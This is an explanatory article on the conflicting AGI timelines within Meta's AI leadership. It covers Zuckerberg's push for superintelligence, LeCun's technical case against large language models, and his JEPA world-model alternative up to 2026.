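# Conflicting AGI timelines within Meta's AI leadership

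## Who disagreed at Meta, and about what

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, disagreed about AI timelines. Zuckerberg thought that AI more capable than people was close enough for Meta to reorganize itself around building it. LeCun thought that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Meta's own Llama models, would never reason and plan as people do, and that his preferred alternative might need about a decade. In mid-2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work under Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old entrepreneur, and LeCun began reporting to Wang. On 19 November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave at the end of the year to pursue his own research in a start-up, according to Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025).

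LeCun and Zuckerberg used different words for the goal, and LeCun was mostly talking about a technique while Zuckerberg was mostly talking about what Meta should build and pay for. Their statements are therefore hard to read as different dates for the same event.

### The people

Zuckerberg founded Meta as Facebook in 2004 and still runs it. He is not an AI researcher, but his views on timelines matter because he decides what the company funds.

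LeCun joined the company in December 2013 to start its AI research laboratory. According to Smith (2025), in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor*, he developed convolutional neural networks, which let computers recognize images, in the late 1980s, and later shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep neural networks. So his doubts about LLMs never extended to neural networks in general. He spent 12 years at the company, five as the laboratory's founding director and seven as chief AI scientist (VCPost, 2025).

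LeCun reported to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, until the 2025 reorganization, and to Wang afterward. Wang had co-founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for other firms' models. He joined Meta in June 2025 as its first chief AI officer, in a deal that also gave Meta 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) points out that he had never led the training of a frontier model.

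Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on the original ChatGPT and on o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, joined from OpenAI in the same month. In July 2025 Zuckerberg named him chief scientist of Wang's new organization (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*), where his job was to develop the next models. Meta now had two chief scientists in AI, both reporting to Wang, and there was some confusion about which of them set the direction. LeCun said that his own role had not changed and had always been "long-term AI research and building the next AI paradigms" (Briefly, *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun clarifies his role*).

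Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, did not publicly take a side on whether LLMs would work, but she had to worry about what would happen to the company's finances if they didn't.

### The units

LeCun's laboratory is FAIR, originally Facebook Artificial Intelligence Research and now Fundamental AI Research. He called its creation his "proudest non-technical accomplishment". FAIR did long-range research, while a separate product group, GenAI, built the later Llama models until the 2025 reorganization.

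Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) in June 2025 to bring Meta's AI teams together under Wang. According to his staff memo, which Goldman (2025) obtained for *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*, MSL included the existing foundations, product and FAIR teams and a new lab for the next generation of models. FAIR thus became part of a division named for a goal that FAIR's founder did not think the company's main technology could reach.

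TBD Lab is the small group inside MSL that trains Meta's largest models. It is Wang's own research group, and Soha's *Alexandr Wang dẫn dắt Meta phát triển AI* describes it as secretive. In April 2026 it produced Muse Spark, the first large model of the new era. According to Exame, the core group working on the models has fewer than 200 people, perhaps nearer 100. Meta as a whole employed 66,775 at the end of September 2026. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to Meta's priorities, since a few researchers can use an enormous amount of computing power.

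### Words for the goal

An LLM is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers usually then train it further, for instance to follow instructions or work through problems in steps.

LeCun wanted a different kind of system, built around a world model, which is a learned internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A system with a good world model could test a plan internally before acting on it. LeCun expected such systems to learn from video and spatial data instead of relying on text alone. His own design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts abstract representations of what comes next rather than every pixel or word. In a later article on LeCun's start-up, Smith (2025) lists an understanding of physics and persistent memory among the company's aims.

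The intended result of this work has several names. LeCun preferred "human-level AI", meaning a machine that matches people across the range of what they can do, including in the physical world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that surpasses the best humans in virtually every field. Goldman notes that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed formal definition, and Meta's leaders used the terms loosely. For example, Wagner described the superintelligence group as trying to build models that do tasks "as well as or better than humans", but doing tasks as well as humans is closer to AGI.

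Zuckerberg set out Meta's term "personal superintelligence" on 30 July 2025 in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short essay under his signature. He meant very capable AI that each user directs towards their own goals. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. The essay is about who controls the AI and what they use it for, and it includes no test for whether personal superintelligence has arrived.

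The choice of word matters a great deal for a hypothetical model that proves theorems as well as the best mathematicians and handles ordinary desk work competently, but cannot control a robot well enough to carry a full glass across an unfamiliar kitchen, as a seven-year-old can. The mathematical ability is plausible. In November 2026, Wang pointed to a claimed proof, made with the help of an AI system, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). The example does not depend on the proof being correct. When LeCun announced his departure, Channels TV still described robots that adapt to situations nobody programmed them for as something that a breakthrough might make possible.

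| Term | What a system must do | The theorem-prover that spills the water |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Match people across everything they can do, including physical tasks | Fails |
| AGI | Match people at most intellectual tasks | Passes |
| Superintelligence | Surpass the best humans in virtually every field | Fails, since competent desk work is not better than the best |
| Personal superintelligence | Help each user towards goals that the user chooses | Unclear, since Zuckerberg set no threshold |

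On the day such a model appeared, Zuckerberg could announce AGI and LeCun could reply that human-level AI was still years off, and both would be correct. They would also disagree about how much the spilled water mattered. In the same post, Wang argued that a shortage of raw intelligence was becoming less of an obstacle to AI surpassing people, while specialized knowledge, experimentation and practical implementation were becoming more of one. LeCun considers understanding the physical world a large part of intelligence, so in his view a system without it lacks something central.

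### Dates, methods and plans

Three sorts of statement run together in most accounts of the dispute.

Zuckerberg came close in his essay to saying when superintelligence would arrive, but he named no year. He wrote that it was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade seemed likely to be the "decisive period" for the path the technology would take. That does not mean he expected superintelligence before 2030, because the years that decide who builds a technology, and for what purpose, can come before the technology does. He said he thought it was near because Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly for now. This is a mild version of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve the AI systems that succeed them. If that process took hold, every level of AI would arrive sooner, so even slow improvement was important to his argument.

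A method claim is about which technical approach can or cannot reach a given level. LeCun's best-known position, that LLMs will never achieve human-level reasoning and planning, is a method claim with no date attached. He also made a date claim, that world models might take about a decade to mature, but it was about his own approach and he held it more loosely. He did think human-level AI was achievable, and he left Meta to found a company to build it.

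A planning assumption is a date that a company acts on because being late would hurt it, even if it thinks another date is more likely. A family does something similar when it buys fire insurance without expecting a fire that year.

A company can reasonably plan for superintelligence within three years without forecasting it. Suppose that superintelligence arrives in that time with probability *p*. If Meta builds for it and it does not come, Meta wastes an amount *C*. If Meta does not build and it does come, Meta loses an amount *L*. Ignoring everything else, building is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). As an invented example, suppose *L* is nine times *C* and a chief executive puts the chance at 15%. The threshold is 10%, so by his own estimates he is right to spend as though superintelligence will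 come within three years, even though he thinks it probably won't. An outsider who sees only the spending can't work out the forecast without knowing *C* and *L*, and Meta has published neither.

Both costs appear in what Meta's executives later recalled. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts a podcast on which Zuckerberg described discussions in late 2025 about committing "$100 billion or $200 billion", a figure he gave off the cuff, and remembered asking Wang, "Alex, you sure this is going to work?" Wang recalled that Li took him aside several times around then to warn him that a bad model would be "very, very bad in financial terms". Li was worried about *C*, while Zuckerberg went ahead without being sure. This looks like acting on a planning assumption, but the evidence is weaker than it might seem. Zuckerberg and Wang were telling the story a year later, after the models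 had begun to do well, and the doubt they described was about whether Meta's next model would be good, not about when superintelligence will arrive.

### Where the positions collide

Put bluntly, LeCun's position is that LLMs will not reach AGI, and Zuckerberg's is that Meta should be ready for it within three years (a round number for the sake of argument). These positions are compatible because LeCun rules out one technique but gives no date for AGI, and Zuckerberg's call to prepare doesn't depend on LLMs being the technique that works. Someone could hold both by believing that LLMs are a dead end, that another method has a modest chance of succeeding by 2028, and that Meta should have the data centres and researchers in place in case it does.

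Even if Zuckerberg had flatly predicted superintelligence within three years, that would not contradict LeCun's claim about LLMs, since something other than LLMs might get there first. It would be hard to reconcile with LeCun's estimate of a decade for world models. But someone who thought a decade most likely could still agree to prepare for an earlier arrival, for the reason shown by the arithmetic.

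The two positions conflict if we also assume that nearly all of Meta's money goes into LLMs. If LeCun is right, no LLM will reach the goal, so almost none of the money would go to anything that could. Meta would then spend a fortune on preparing and still be unprepared, however early or late the goal turned out to be. Under that assumption, Zuckerberg and LeCun could not both be satisfied with the same budget, and their disagreement about research becomes a fight over what the company does.

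Meta's accounts do not show whether the premise is true. Its capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and servers, was $72.2 billion in 2025. Meta (2026) reported $34.91 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone and forecast $135–145 billion for the year, but did not divide these totals between LLMs and everything else the company runs on its machines. Building a data centre also does not commit Meta to one method, because the same servers can train an LLM one month and a world model the next, or rank advertisements. Meta would therefore recover part of *C* if superintelligence failed to appear.

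So the premise has to be narrowed from buildings to which researchers Meta hires and which projects get computing time. The evidence supports this version better. Smith said Zuckerberg had turned towards rapidly deploying LLMs and AI products, and former employees had told *Fortune* that FAIR was "dying a slow death" while commercially focused teams took priority. This testimony comes from people who had left and includes no figures, so it supports "mostly" better than "almost wholly". Meta also kept some interest in the alternative. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that Meta planned to partner with LeCun's start-up, though the details were still open when he announced his exit.

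## LeCun's case against language models, 2022 to 2025

In May 2022 AI researchers were arguing, mostly on Twitter, about whether they already knew how to build general intelligence. Gato, a model from Google's laboratory DeepMind, had prompted the argument. According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, Gato processed text, images and robots' joint movements as the same kind of token sequence, which let a single network write text, play video games and control a robot arm. DeepMind considered it an important step towards a generalist AI, and the natural next move was to make it bigger.

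In a post that month, LeCun replied that scale was necessary but not sufficient. He wrote that the field still lacked some fundamental concepts, and that nobody could predict how long the work would take because nobody knew how many were missing.

Some weeks later he published a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposing an alternative design. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts what would follow from an action, and a cost module scores how bad the result would be. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory keeps track of events, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task. LeCun did not claim to have built this system. In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he compared the paper to someone calling for rockets to be built and offering the basic principles but no details. He cared most about the world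 model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* had already presented common sense as a collection of such models, which people use to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible.

LeCun made his fullest spoken case in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He named four abilities he considered essential to intelligence: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He said LLMs had none of these, or only in a very primitive form. He also said that LLMs were useful and that a whole industry could grow up around them, which people tend to leave out when they quote him. In a public conversation in July 2025, recorded in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he complained that he had only ever called LLMs a dead end for reaching human-level AI, not a dead end in general.

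His supporting arguments are of very unequal quality, and one of the best known is probably the worst.

### Errors that pile up

An LLM produces an answer one token at a time. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. Engineers call this autoregressive generation, and LeCun usually directs his criticism at "autoregressive LLMs". He worries that each pick has some chance of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers.

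If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, independent of the tokens before it, and the model cannot recover from an error, then an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens (a short paragraph) is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. Better models would only postpone the problem. A model with a tenth of the error rate would get a 1,000-token answer right about 37% of the time, the same as the first model's rate for 100 tokens.

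LeCun told Fridman that the independence of errors was "a very strong assumption", and he was right. The risk of error varies greatly from token to token. Grammar and context nearly determine most tokens, and the risk is concentrated in a few choices, such as which method to use in a proof. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten such choices, each with a 1% risk of error, and no risk anywhere else, it will be correct about 90% of the time.

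The assumption that errors are permanent weakens the argument even more. Suppose a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r* at each later token. This could happen because the faulty step is now part of the model's input, so the model can correct it. The chance of being on track then settles at *r* / (*e* + *r*). With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, that is about 91%, at both 1,000 tokens and a million. The value of *r* is invented, but any constant value above zero keeps the chance of being on track from falling towards zero. The original formula still applies to irreversible mistakes, such as an AI agent deleting the only copy of a file, but *e* must then be the rate of those mistakes alone, which is presumably much lower than the overall error rate.

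LeCun has since supplied a good test himself. In *World Models*, his slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) granted that AI can write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the best school-age mathematicians write proofs. If a proof and the working behind it take 10,000 tokens, the formula gives at least a 50% chance of success only when the error rate per token is below about one in 14,000. Models may have an error rate that low, or they may correct themselves along the way. In either case, the formula gives no reason to think that answers of this length must fail.

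Fridman had suggested something similar in the interview, asking whether a model might be pulled back towards the truth because most of its training text is true. LeCun replied instead that developers can refine a model on the questions most people ask, and might cover 80% of them, but that the remaining unusual questions are too numerous for anyone to cover. He said people had derailed models by adding a string of random characters to a question, or by translating a few of its words into another language. In his view, such a system ends up as something like a giant lookup table.

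This argument is better than the one about *n* tokens because it concerns unfamiliar inputs and would apply even to a one-word answer. It is also an empirical claim, and mathematics is a difficult case for it. The olympiad's organizers set new problems every year, so a lookup table should do badly. LeCun asked, on the same slide as his concession about the olympiad, why AI systems can't solve new problems at first sight by searching for a solution. Those two bullet points are hard to reconcile unless "new" means a kind of problem unlike any the system has practiced on, which is a much narrower complaint than the one he made in 2024.

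### Thinking for longer

Another reason LeCun called LLM reasoning primitive was that every token takes the same amount of computation. The network has a fixed number of layers and the input passes through all of them once, so a token gets no more computation when the question is hard, or even when it has no answer. People slow down for difficult questions. LeCun said a very experienced chess player can play a beginner without really thinking, but has to think for a while against another experienced player.

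The description is correct, but as he mentioned himself, the total computation is proportional to the number of tokens. A model that writes 5,000 tokens of working before it answers yes or no uses about 5,000 times as much computation as one that answers immediately. Developers can therefore increase the computation a model applies to a question by letting it write more before it answers.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, six months after the interview. It had trained the model to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward for success. LeCun had told Fridman that developers should use reinforcement learning as little as possible because it needs so many attempts to learn anything. He had also predicted that within the next few years many systems would be able to plan an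 answer before giving it, and that their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. Such systems arrived well within that time, but they were autoregressive LLMs with additional training, so his opponents were closer to right on this point.

He was still using the argument in July 2025, when Digital Watch reported him as saying that an LLM asked for a yes or no can devote only a fixed amount of computation to the answer. By then this was true only of a model that had to answer at once. He also said that people mostly think by manipulating an abstract mental picture of a situation, which they don't need to write down "unless you do mathematics" or perhaps coding. Those are large exceptions, and in both areas software can often check an answer easily, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal.

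LeCun's remaining argument is about efficiency. He told Fridman that LLM-based systems can search for good answers, but only by generating a lot of candidates and keeping the best, which he called "incredibly wasteful". He would prefer an energy-based model, a network that takes a question and a proposed answer and outputs a single number, near zero if the two fit together and higher if they don't. The system would then refine one answer instead of generating many. It starts with a rough internal representation of an answer, calculates which small change would lower the number, makes the change, and repeats. A decoder turns the result into words only at the end.

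LeCun may well be right that walking is better, but calling a method wasteful is a weaker criticism than calling it impossible, and a company that can spend tens of billions of dollars on computers can tolerate a lot of waste. In his 2026 slides, he makes a similar complaint about AI agents, asking why they need enormous numbers of examples to imitate or massive simulation. He is questioning how much data or simulation a capability requires, which assumes that developers can get the capability with enough of either.

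### How much a four-year-old has seen

In 2024 LeCun argued that a large language model trains on far less data than a young child takes in through sight. He put the model's training text at about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes each, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old, he said, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times as much as the text. He concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world, and very little of it through language.

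In July 2025 LeCun said that a four-year-old had taken in as much information through vision as the biggest LLMs had from text, rather than fifty times as much, as he had said before. A rate of 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure, would produce roughly that result, since 16,000 hours would come to about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. In 2026 he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 400,000 years of reading, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. It is a little suspicious that his conclusion stayed the same after the factor of fifty disappeared, but it would still be remarkable if four years of vision supplied as much information as all the text online.

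A more serious difficulty is that bytes do not measure how much there is to learn. A camera pointed at a wall for an hour records many bytes but almost no information. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, since people throw away the boring parts before writing. LeCun agreed, but replied that compression makes text worse for self-supervised learning, in which developers hide part of the data and train a network to fill it in from the rest. Repetitive data helps because the network needs clues to the hidden part. The reply makes sense in principle, but self-supervised learning had worked extraordinarily well on text, as LeCun said elsewhere in the same interview, while his own group had failed for about ten years to get good results from video by predicting pixels.

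Another objection is that children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason and plan. LeCun could point to the other senses, since he told Fridman that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision and hearing a little less. If that is right, the example counts against the importance of sight but not against the importance of the senses in general.

Fridman's best objection was that physics is implicit in text. Nobody needs to write down that cups fall, because millions of people have joked about knocked-over cups, and a big enough model could infer gravity from the jokes. LeCun thought that most of what babies learn never appears in text in any form, since people don't tell each other what everyone knows. Counting bytes can't settle this, so one would have to find facts about the physical world that any toddler knows, that no one has written down and that an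 LLM reliably gets wrong, and then check whether larger models still got them wrong.

The argument only works against models that learn from text alone. The Financial News' *'AI Scholar' Yann LeCun* (2025) reports that he told a conference in Seoul in October 2025 that text alone cannot achieve human-level AI. A proponent of LLMs could accept this and add pictures and video to the training data. LeCun had considered that option in 2024 and called the existing attempts "hacks". The usual method was to train a separate vision system, convert its output into something like tokens, and feed those to the language model. He thought this used language as a crutch for bad vision. So his case depends less on the quantity of text than on whether a token predictor can learn from video at all.

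### Predicting without drawing

Training a network to predict what comes next is harder with video than with text. A language model can spread its probability over a finite list of tokens, but nobody has a usable list of all possible video frames. If a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames may suggest that a wall and a lamp will appear, but they don't determine the pattern on the carpet. A network that must output a single value for every pixel of the next frame tends to produce a blurry average of the possibilities.

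LeCun acknowledged in 2025 that generative systems could make attractive video, so the blur is weaker evidence than it was. He still argued that making good-looking video is a long way from understanding the underlying physics. When his colleagues took the internal representations of systems trained to reconstruct images and used them for other tasks, such as recognizing objects, the results were poor. The same network did much better when they trained it on labelled pictures, so he blamed the training method, not the network.

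JEPA is his way around the carpet. For video, training goes roughly like this:

1. Take a short clip and mask part of it. In V-JEPA, the version that FAIR published in early 2024, the mask covers the same region in each of about 16 frames.
2. Run the masked clip through an encoder, a network that converts it into an abstract representation (in practice, a long list of numbers). Run the complete clip through a second encoder, which is nearly a copy of the one for the masked clip.
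3. Give the masked clip's representation to another network, the predictor, which estimates the complete clip's representation.
4. Measure how far the estimate is from the real thing, and adjust the networks to reduce the distance.

Training reduces the distance ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E′*(*y*)‖, where *x* is the masked clip, *y* the complete clip, *E* and *E′* the two encoders and *P* the predictor. This distance compares representations rather than pixels. LeCun's example is a car driving past trees on a windy day. A pixel predictor has to predict the position of every leaf, whereas a JEPA encoder can record that there are moving leaves and drop the other details, which would only make the prediction worse.

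The system can easily reduce the distance to zero without learning anything if both encoders output the same numbers for every clip. Researchers call this collapse. Contrastive learning, the older remedy, uses pairs of images known to be different and trains the system to push their representations apart, but it can require an enormous number of pairs. LeCun prefers methods that need no such pairs. One family of methods trains only the predictor and the encoder for the masked clip, while the encoder for the complete clip is updated as a copy of the first. Another approach adds a term to the training objective that penalizes representations containing too little information.

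To turn this into a world model, developers also give the predictor an action, such as turning a steering wheel ten degrees to the right, and it estimates the next state from the current state and the action. The system can then plan by searching for the sequence of actions whose predicted final state is closest to the goal. LeCun noted that engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, using equations they wrote by hand. He proposes replacing those equations with a model learned from video.

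LeCun agreed that an LLM can write a plan for getting from New York to Paris if its training included similar plans. It can list steps such as "go to the airport" and "take a taxi", but words are no use for the lower-level steps, such as standing up from a chair or moving particular muscles from one millisecond to the next. A person plans the trip at several levels and fills in the details only when they are needed. LeCun considered this hierarchical planning essential for any complicated action, and said that nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels. That was as true of JEPA as of LLMs, so his criticism of LLMs' planning compared them with a system that didn't exist.

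### V-JEPA 2

In June 2025 his colleagues at Meta presented V-JEPA 2, a model based on this idea. *World Models*, a June 2026 survey of the field, reports that they trained it on more than a million hours of internet video. On Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, it identified the action correctly 77.3% of the time. On Epic-Kitchens-100, where the task is to watch video of someone cooking and predict their next action, it scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right action is among five guesses. The survey calls this state of the art, though it means the right action was missing from the five guesses more often than not.

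The robot experiment matters more for LeCun's argument. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the paper on the system, describes further training the model on 62 hours of robot video from Droid, a public dataset. The video had no labels for which task the robot was doing or whether it had succeeded. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, then controlled robot arms in new environments, grasping and moving objects by planning towards a goal, without task-specific training or rewards.

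Sixty-two hours is very little robot data, so the result is probably the best evidence for LeCun's view that a system that has first learned how the world works can learn a physical skill with little additional training data. However, as the paper states openly, the researchers supplied the subgoals for tasks with several stages, which is the part of planning that corresponds to "first get to the airport". The experiment therefore did not advance hierarchical planning beyond where it had been in 2024.

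V-JEPA 2's million hours of video is more than sixty times the 16,000 hours for which a four-year-old has been awake. If machines mainly lacked visual data, the model should have been well ahead of the child, but it could not be relied on to clear a table. Internet video may be the wrong kind of data, since it jumps between unrelated scenes and the viewer cannot touch anything. But LeCun had emphasized that babies learn a gigantic amount in their first months just by watching. A defender of JEPA now has to say that the method still learns far less from each hour than a child does, which was one of LeCun's complaints about other methods.

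The two approaches overlap more than the public quarrel suggested. *V-JEPA 2* connected its encoder to a language model to answer questions about video. LeCun had no objection to such combinations, and told Fridman that an LLM could handle the high-level plans while something like JEPA dealt with the physical details. He worried that adding language too early would hide how poor the system's vision was.

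### Clearing the table

LeCun's favourite evidence comes from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that chess and integrals are easy for computers but things people do without thinking are hard. A 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours. A ten-year-old can clear a table and fill the dishwasher after being shown once, or possibly without being shown. LLMs passed the bar exam before any robot could do those chores with so little instruction. At a lecture reported by Columbia Engineering, LeCun said that existing systems understood the world less well than a housecat.

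This part of his case has held up best. Defenders of LLMs may argue that scale solved reasoning, but they cannot yet claim that it has produced robots that can do housework. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports him saying, seven months after he left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, that there were still no domestic robots and no level-five cars. A level-five car can drive itself anywhere a person could, in any conditions. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but they are level four because they operate only within areas their companies have chosen and prepared for. Their developers also needed far more than 20 hours of driving to reach that level.

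The absence of a robot butler could be due to the lack of a world model, but it could also be due to the lack of cheap and reliable hands, training data from robots, or a low enough error rate, since a machine that breaks one plate in a thousand is not acceptable in a home kitchen. Companies could remove some of these obstacles without adopting LeCun's architecture. The same evidence also counts against JEPA, which has not produced a domestic robot either. LeCun is now selling the alternative, so his statement at the same event that LLMs are "completely useless" for video and sensor data deserves some caution, especially since his former colleagues had connected a language model to V-JEPA 2.

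LeCun's claims that language models lack four abilities have therefore not held up equally well. His statement that "they can't really reason" was reasonable for the chatbots of March 2024, but it doesn't fit systems that win mathematical olympiads. Models can make and carry out plans in text and code, though planning physical movement remains hard. His doubts about their understanding of the physical world are still the best supported.

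### When is it no longer an LLM?

In July 2025, *Atlantic* journalist Nicholas Thompson asked LeCun whether LLMs would ever reach human-level intelligence. LeCun answered that something would, but that "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". This answer could make his position impossible to disprove, because any system that reached human-level intelligence could be said not to be an LLM.

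In 2024, LeCun described an LLM as a network that learns to predict the next token from the tokens before it and produces its answers one token after another. By that description, a reasoning model is an LLM, because reinforcement learning changes the network's weights but not the way it generates text. LeCun discussed training with human feedback, which already often used reinforcement learning, as something developers did to LLMs, and he never suggested that it turned them into a different kind of machine. So it seems fair to count the success of reasoning models against his claims about reasoning.

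Tools make the question harder. Suppose a model writes a program to test ten million cases, runs it, reads the output and completes a proof. The combined system has searched for a solution and adjusted the amount of computation to the problem, as LeCun said an intelligent system should. But the search took place outside the network, in software that doesn't predict tokens. LeCun could say with some justification that developers had added one of the missing parts. His opponents could reply that the LLM wrote that part itself, in a few seconds, when the problem required it.

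If an LLM is defined very strictly, as a network that has only ever learned to predict text, with no reinforcement learning, images or tools, then LeCun is probably right that LLMs will not reach human-level AI. But the leading companies no longer build their best systems that way, so this claim is much less important and would be of little use to Meta in judging whether its money was going to the wrong place. To be useful for that, the claim has to cover the systems that companies actually train, and those have been getting better at reasoning.

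### LeCun's dates

LeCun gave his own estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. These can seem to have become much shorter if their exact wording is overlooked.

| When | What he was estimating | His words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Reaching human-level AI | "we can't predict how long it's going to take" | His post in the debate about scale |
| March 2024 | Getting memory, reasoning, planning and learning from video to work together at a human level | "at least a decade and probably much more" | Lex Fridman Podcast |
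| July 2025 | Matching or surpassing people in nearly all domains | "possibly within the next decade" | Digital Watch |
| July 2025 | "being on a good path" to human-level intelligence | "no less than five years", and "probably more" than ten | Digital Watch |

In 2022 LeCun declined to give a number. In March 2024 he thought human-level AI would take at least a decade, which meant 2034 at the earliest. In July 2025 he thought it possible within a decade, which meant by 2035. Taken literally, the last two estimates are compatible, since both would be true if human-level AI arrived at the end of 2034. But the change in wording from "probably much more" to "fairly soon, possibly" suggests that he had grown somewhat more optimistic.

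Five years was the shortest time LeCun could imagine for getting onto a good path to human-level AI, not for reaching it. He immediately added that it was probably more than ten, because there are always unforeseen obstacles. Digital Watch, in the summary above its own transcript, reported this as human-level AI "within 5-10 years". Anyone who read only the summary would have thought that LeCun expected human-level AI by 2035 at the latest.

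LeCun also told Fridman that human-level AI would not arrive as a single event, and that machines would first reach something like the intelligence of a cat or a parrot and improve from there. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that the "general" in AGI is a misnomer because human intelligence is itself quite specialized. He preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, which he pronounced like the French word for friend.

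LeCun told Fridman, as he had written in 2022, that scale was necessary but not sufficient. He guessed that matching the computing power of a human brain would take between 100,000 and a million graphics chips, and might be a couple of decades off. Earlier in the conversation, Fridman had mentioned a video in which Zuckerberg talked about 350,000 such chips.

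## Two views in one company, 2024 to spring 2025

Zuckerberg had posted that video on 18 January 2024 to announce that Meta would build general intelligence. The goal was new for the company but not for its research laboratory, FAIR. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, reported that LeCun set up FAIR with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence. The rest of Facebook had hesitated to have a laboratory because the company had long avoided research with no product attached. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, still judged FAIR by its effect on Facebook's products, though he was more patient with it than he would have been with a product team. FAIR did well by that standard, with work that included the company's automatic translation and RoBERTa, a language system that helped Facebook find hate speech and bullying.

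Jerome Pesenti, who ran both research and applied AI, told Kahn, "I don't believe in AGI." He thought it was wrong to see human intelligence as a single general-purpose system, and he preferred narrower goals, such as software that learns from less data. In May 2020, responding to an article about Elon Musk's views on AI, he tweeted that there was no such thing as AGI, Fox News reported. In a follow-up reproduced by The Next Web, he called AGI "a meaningless concept" and objected to the idea that it would be "upon us very quickly". Pesenti remained head of AI until the summer of 2022. In February of that year, Meta AI was still writing on its blog that the field was "very far" from machines that think and learn as well as people.

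### "Full general intelligence"

In the video, Zuckerberg said it had become clear that the next generation of services "requires building full general intelligence". He said the best AI assistants would need advances in every area, including reasoning, planning, coding and memory. Silicon Republic's *Meta focuses research efforts on 'general intelligence' AI* (2024) quotes his accompanying Threads post, in which he promised to "responsibly" open-source the result so that other people could use and modify it.

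He also promised that Meta would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, and computing power equivalent to 600,000 H100s when its other chips were included. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) cites analysts' estimates that Meta received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and three times as many as any other customer. Unlike Microsoft and Google, Meta had no cloud customers to share its chips with. This plan did not conflict with LeCun's advice, since he also thought scale was necessary.

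Zuckerberg was much vaguer about the goal. "I don't have a one-sentence, pithy definition," he told The Verge, and Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* (2024) describes him as waving his hands at the question. He stressed that intelligence is broad and includes many different abilities. He gave no date and doubted that crossing any particular threshold would feel very profound. Two months later, LeCun similarly told Fridman that human-level AI would not arrive as a single event.

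Their lists of what was missing were also similar. Zuckerberg's included three of LeCun's four essential abilities, with coding in place of understanding the physical world. Zuckerberg could have agreed with nearly all of LeCun's criticisms of current systems and treated the missing abilities as features to add to the next Llama.

Zuckerberg's comments on coding suggest where he and LeCun differed. He told The Verge that Meta had at first seen little need for Llama 2 to write code, because few people would ask programming questions on WhatsApp, but that learning to code turned out to give a language model a better sense of logic in general. If one skill improves others in this way, developers can make an LLM more general by adding skills. LeCun did not think this would ever be enough to reach general intelligence. But Zuckerberg was describing one improvement, and he did not claim that LLMs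 would get there. His announcement did not say when general intelligence would arrive or what method would produce it, so LeCun could keep expressing his existing views without contradicting it.

### LeCun in the same months

LeCun kept saying this, often and in public. He also agreed with Zuckerberg about why Meta should want such a system. In slides for a Harvard lecture on 28 March 2024, LeCun (2024) argued that AI assistants would soon mediate all our dealings with the digital world, partly through smart glasses, and that this required human-level AI. Zuckerberg had said much the same in his video, where he presented glasses as a way for an assistant to see and hear what its user does.

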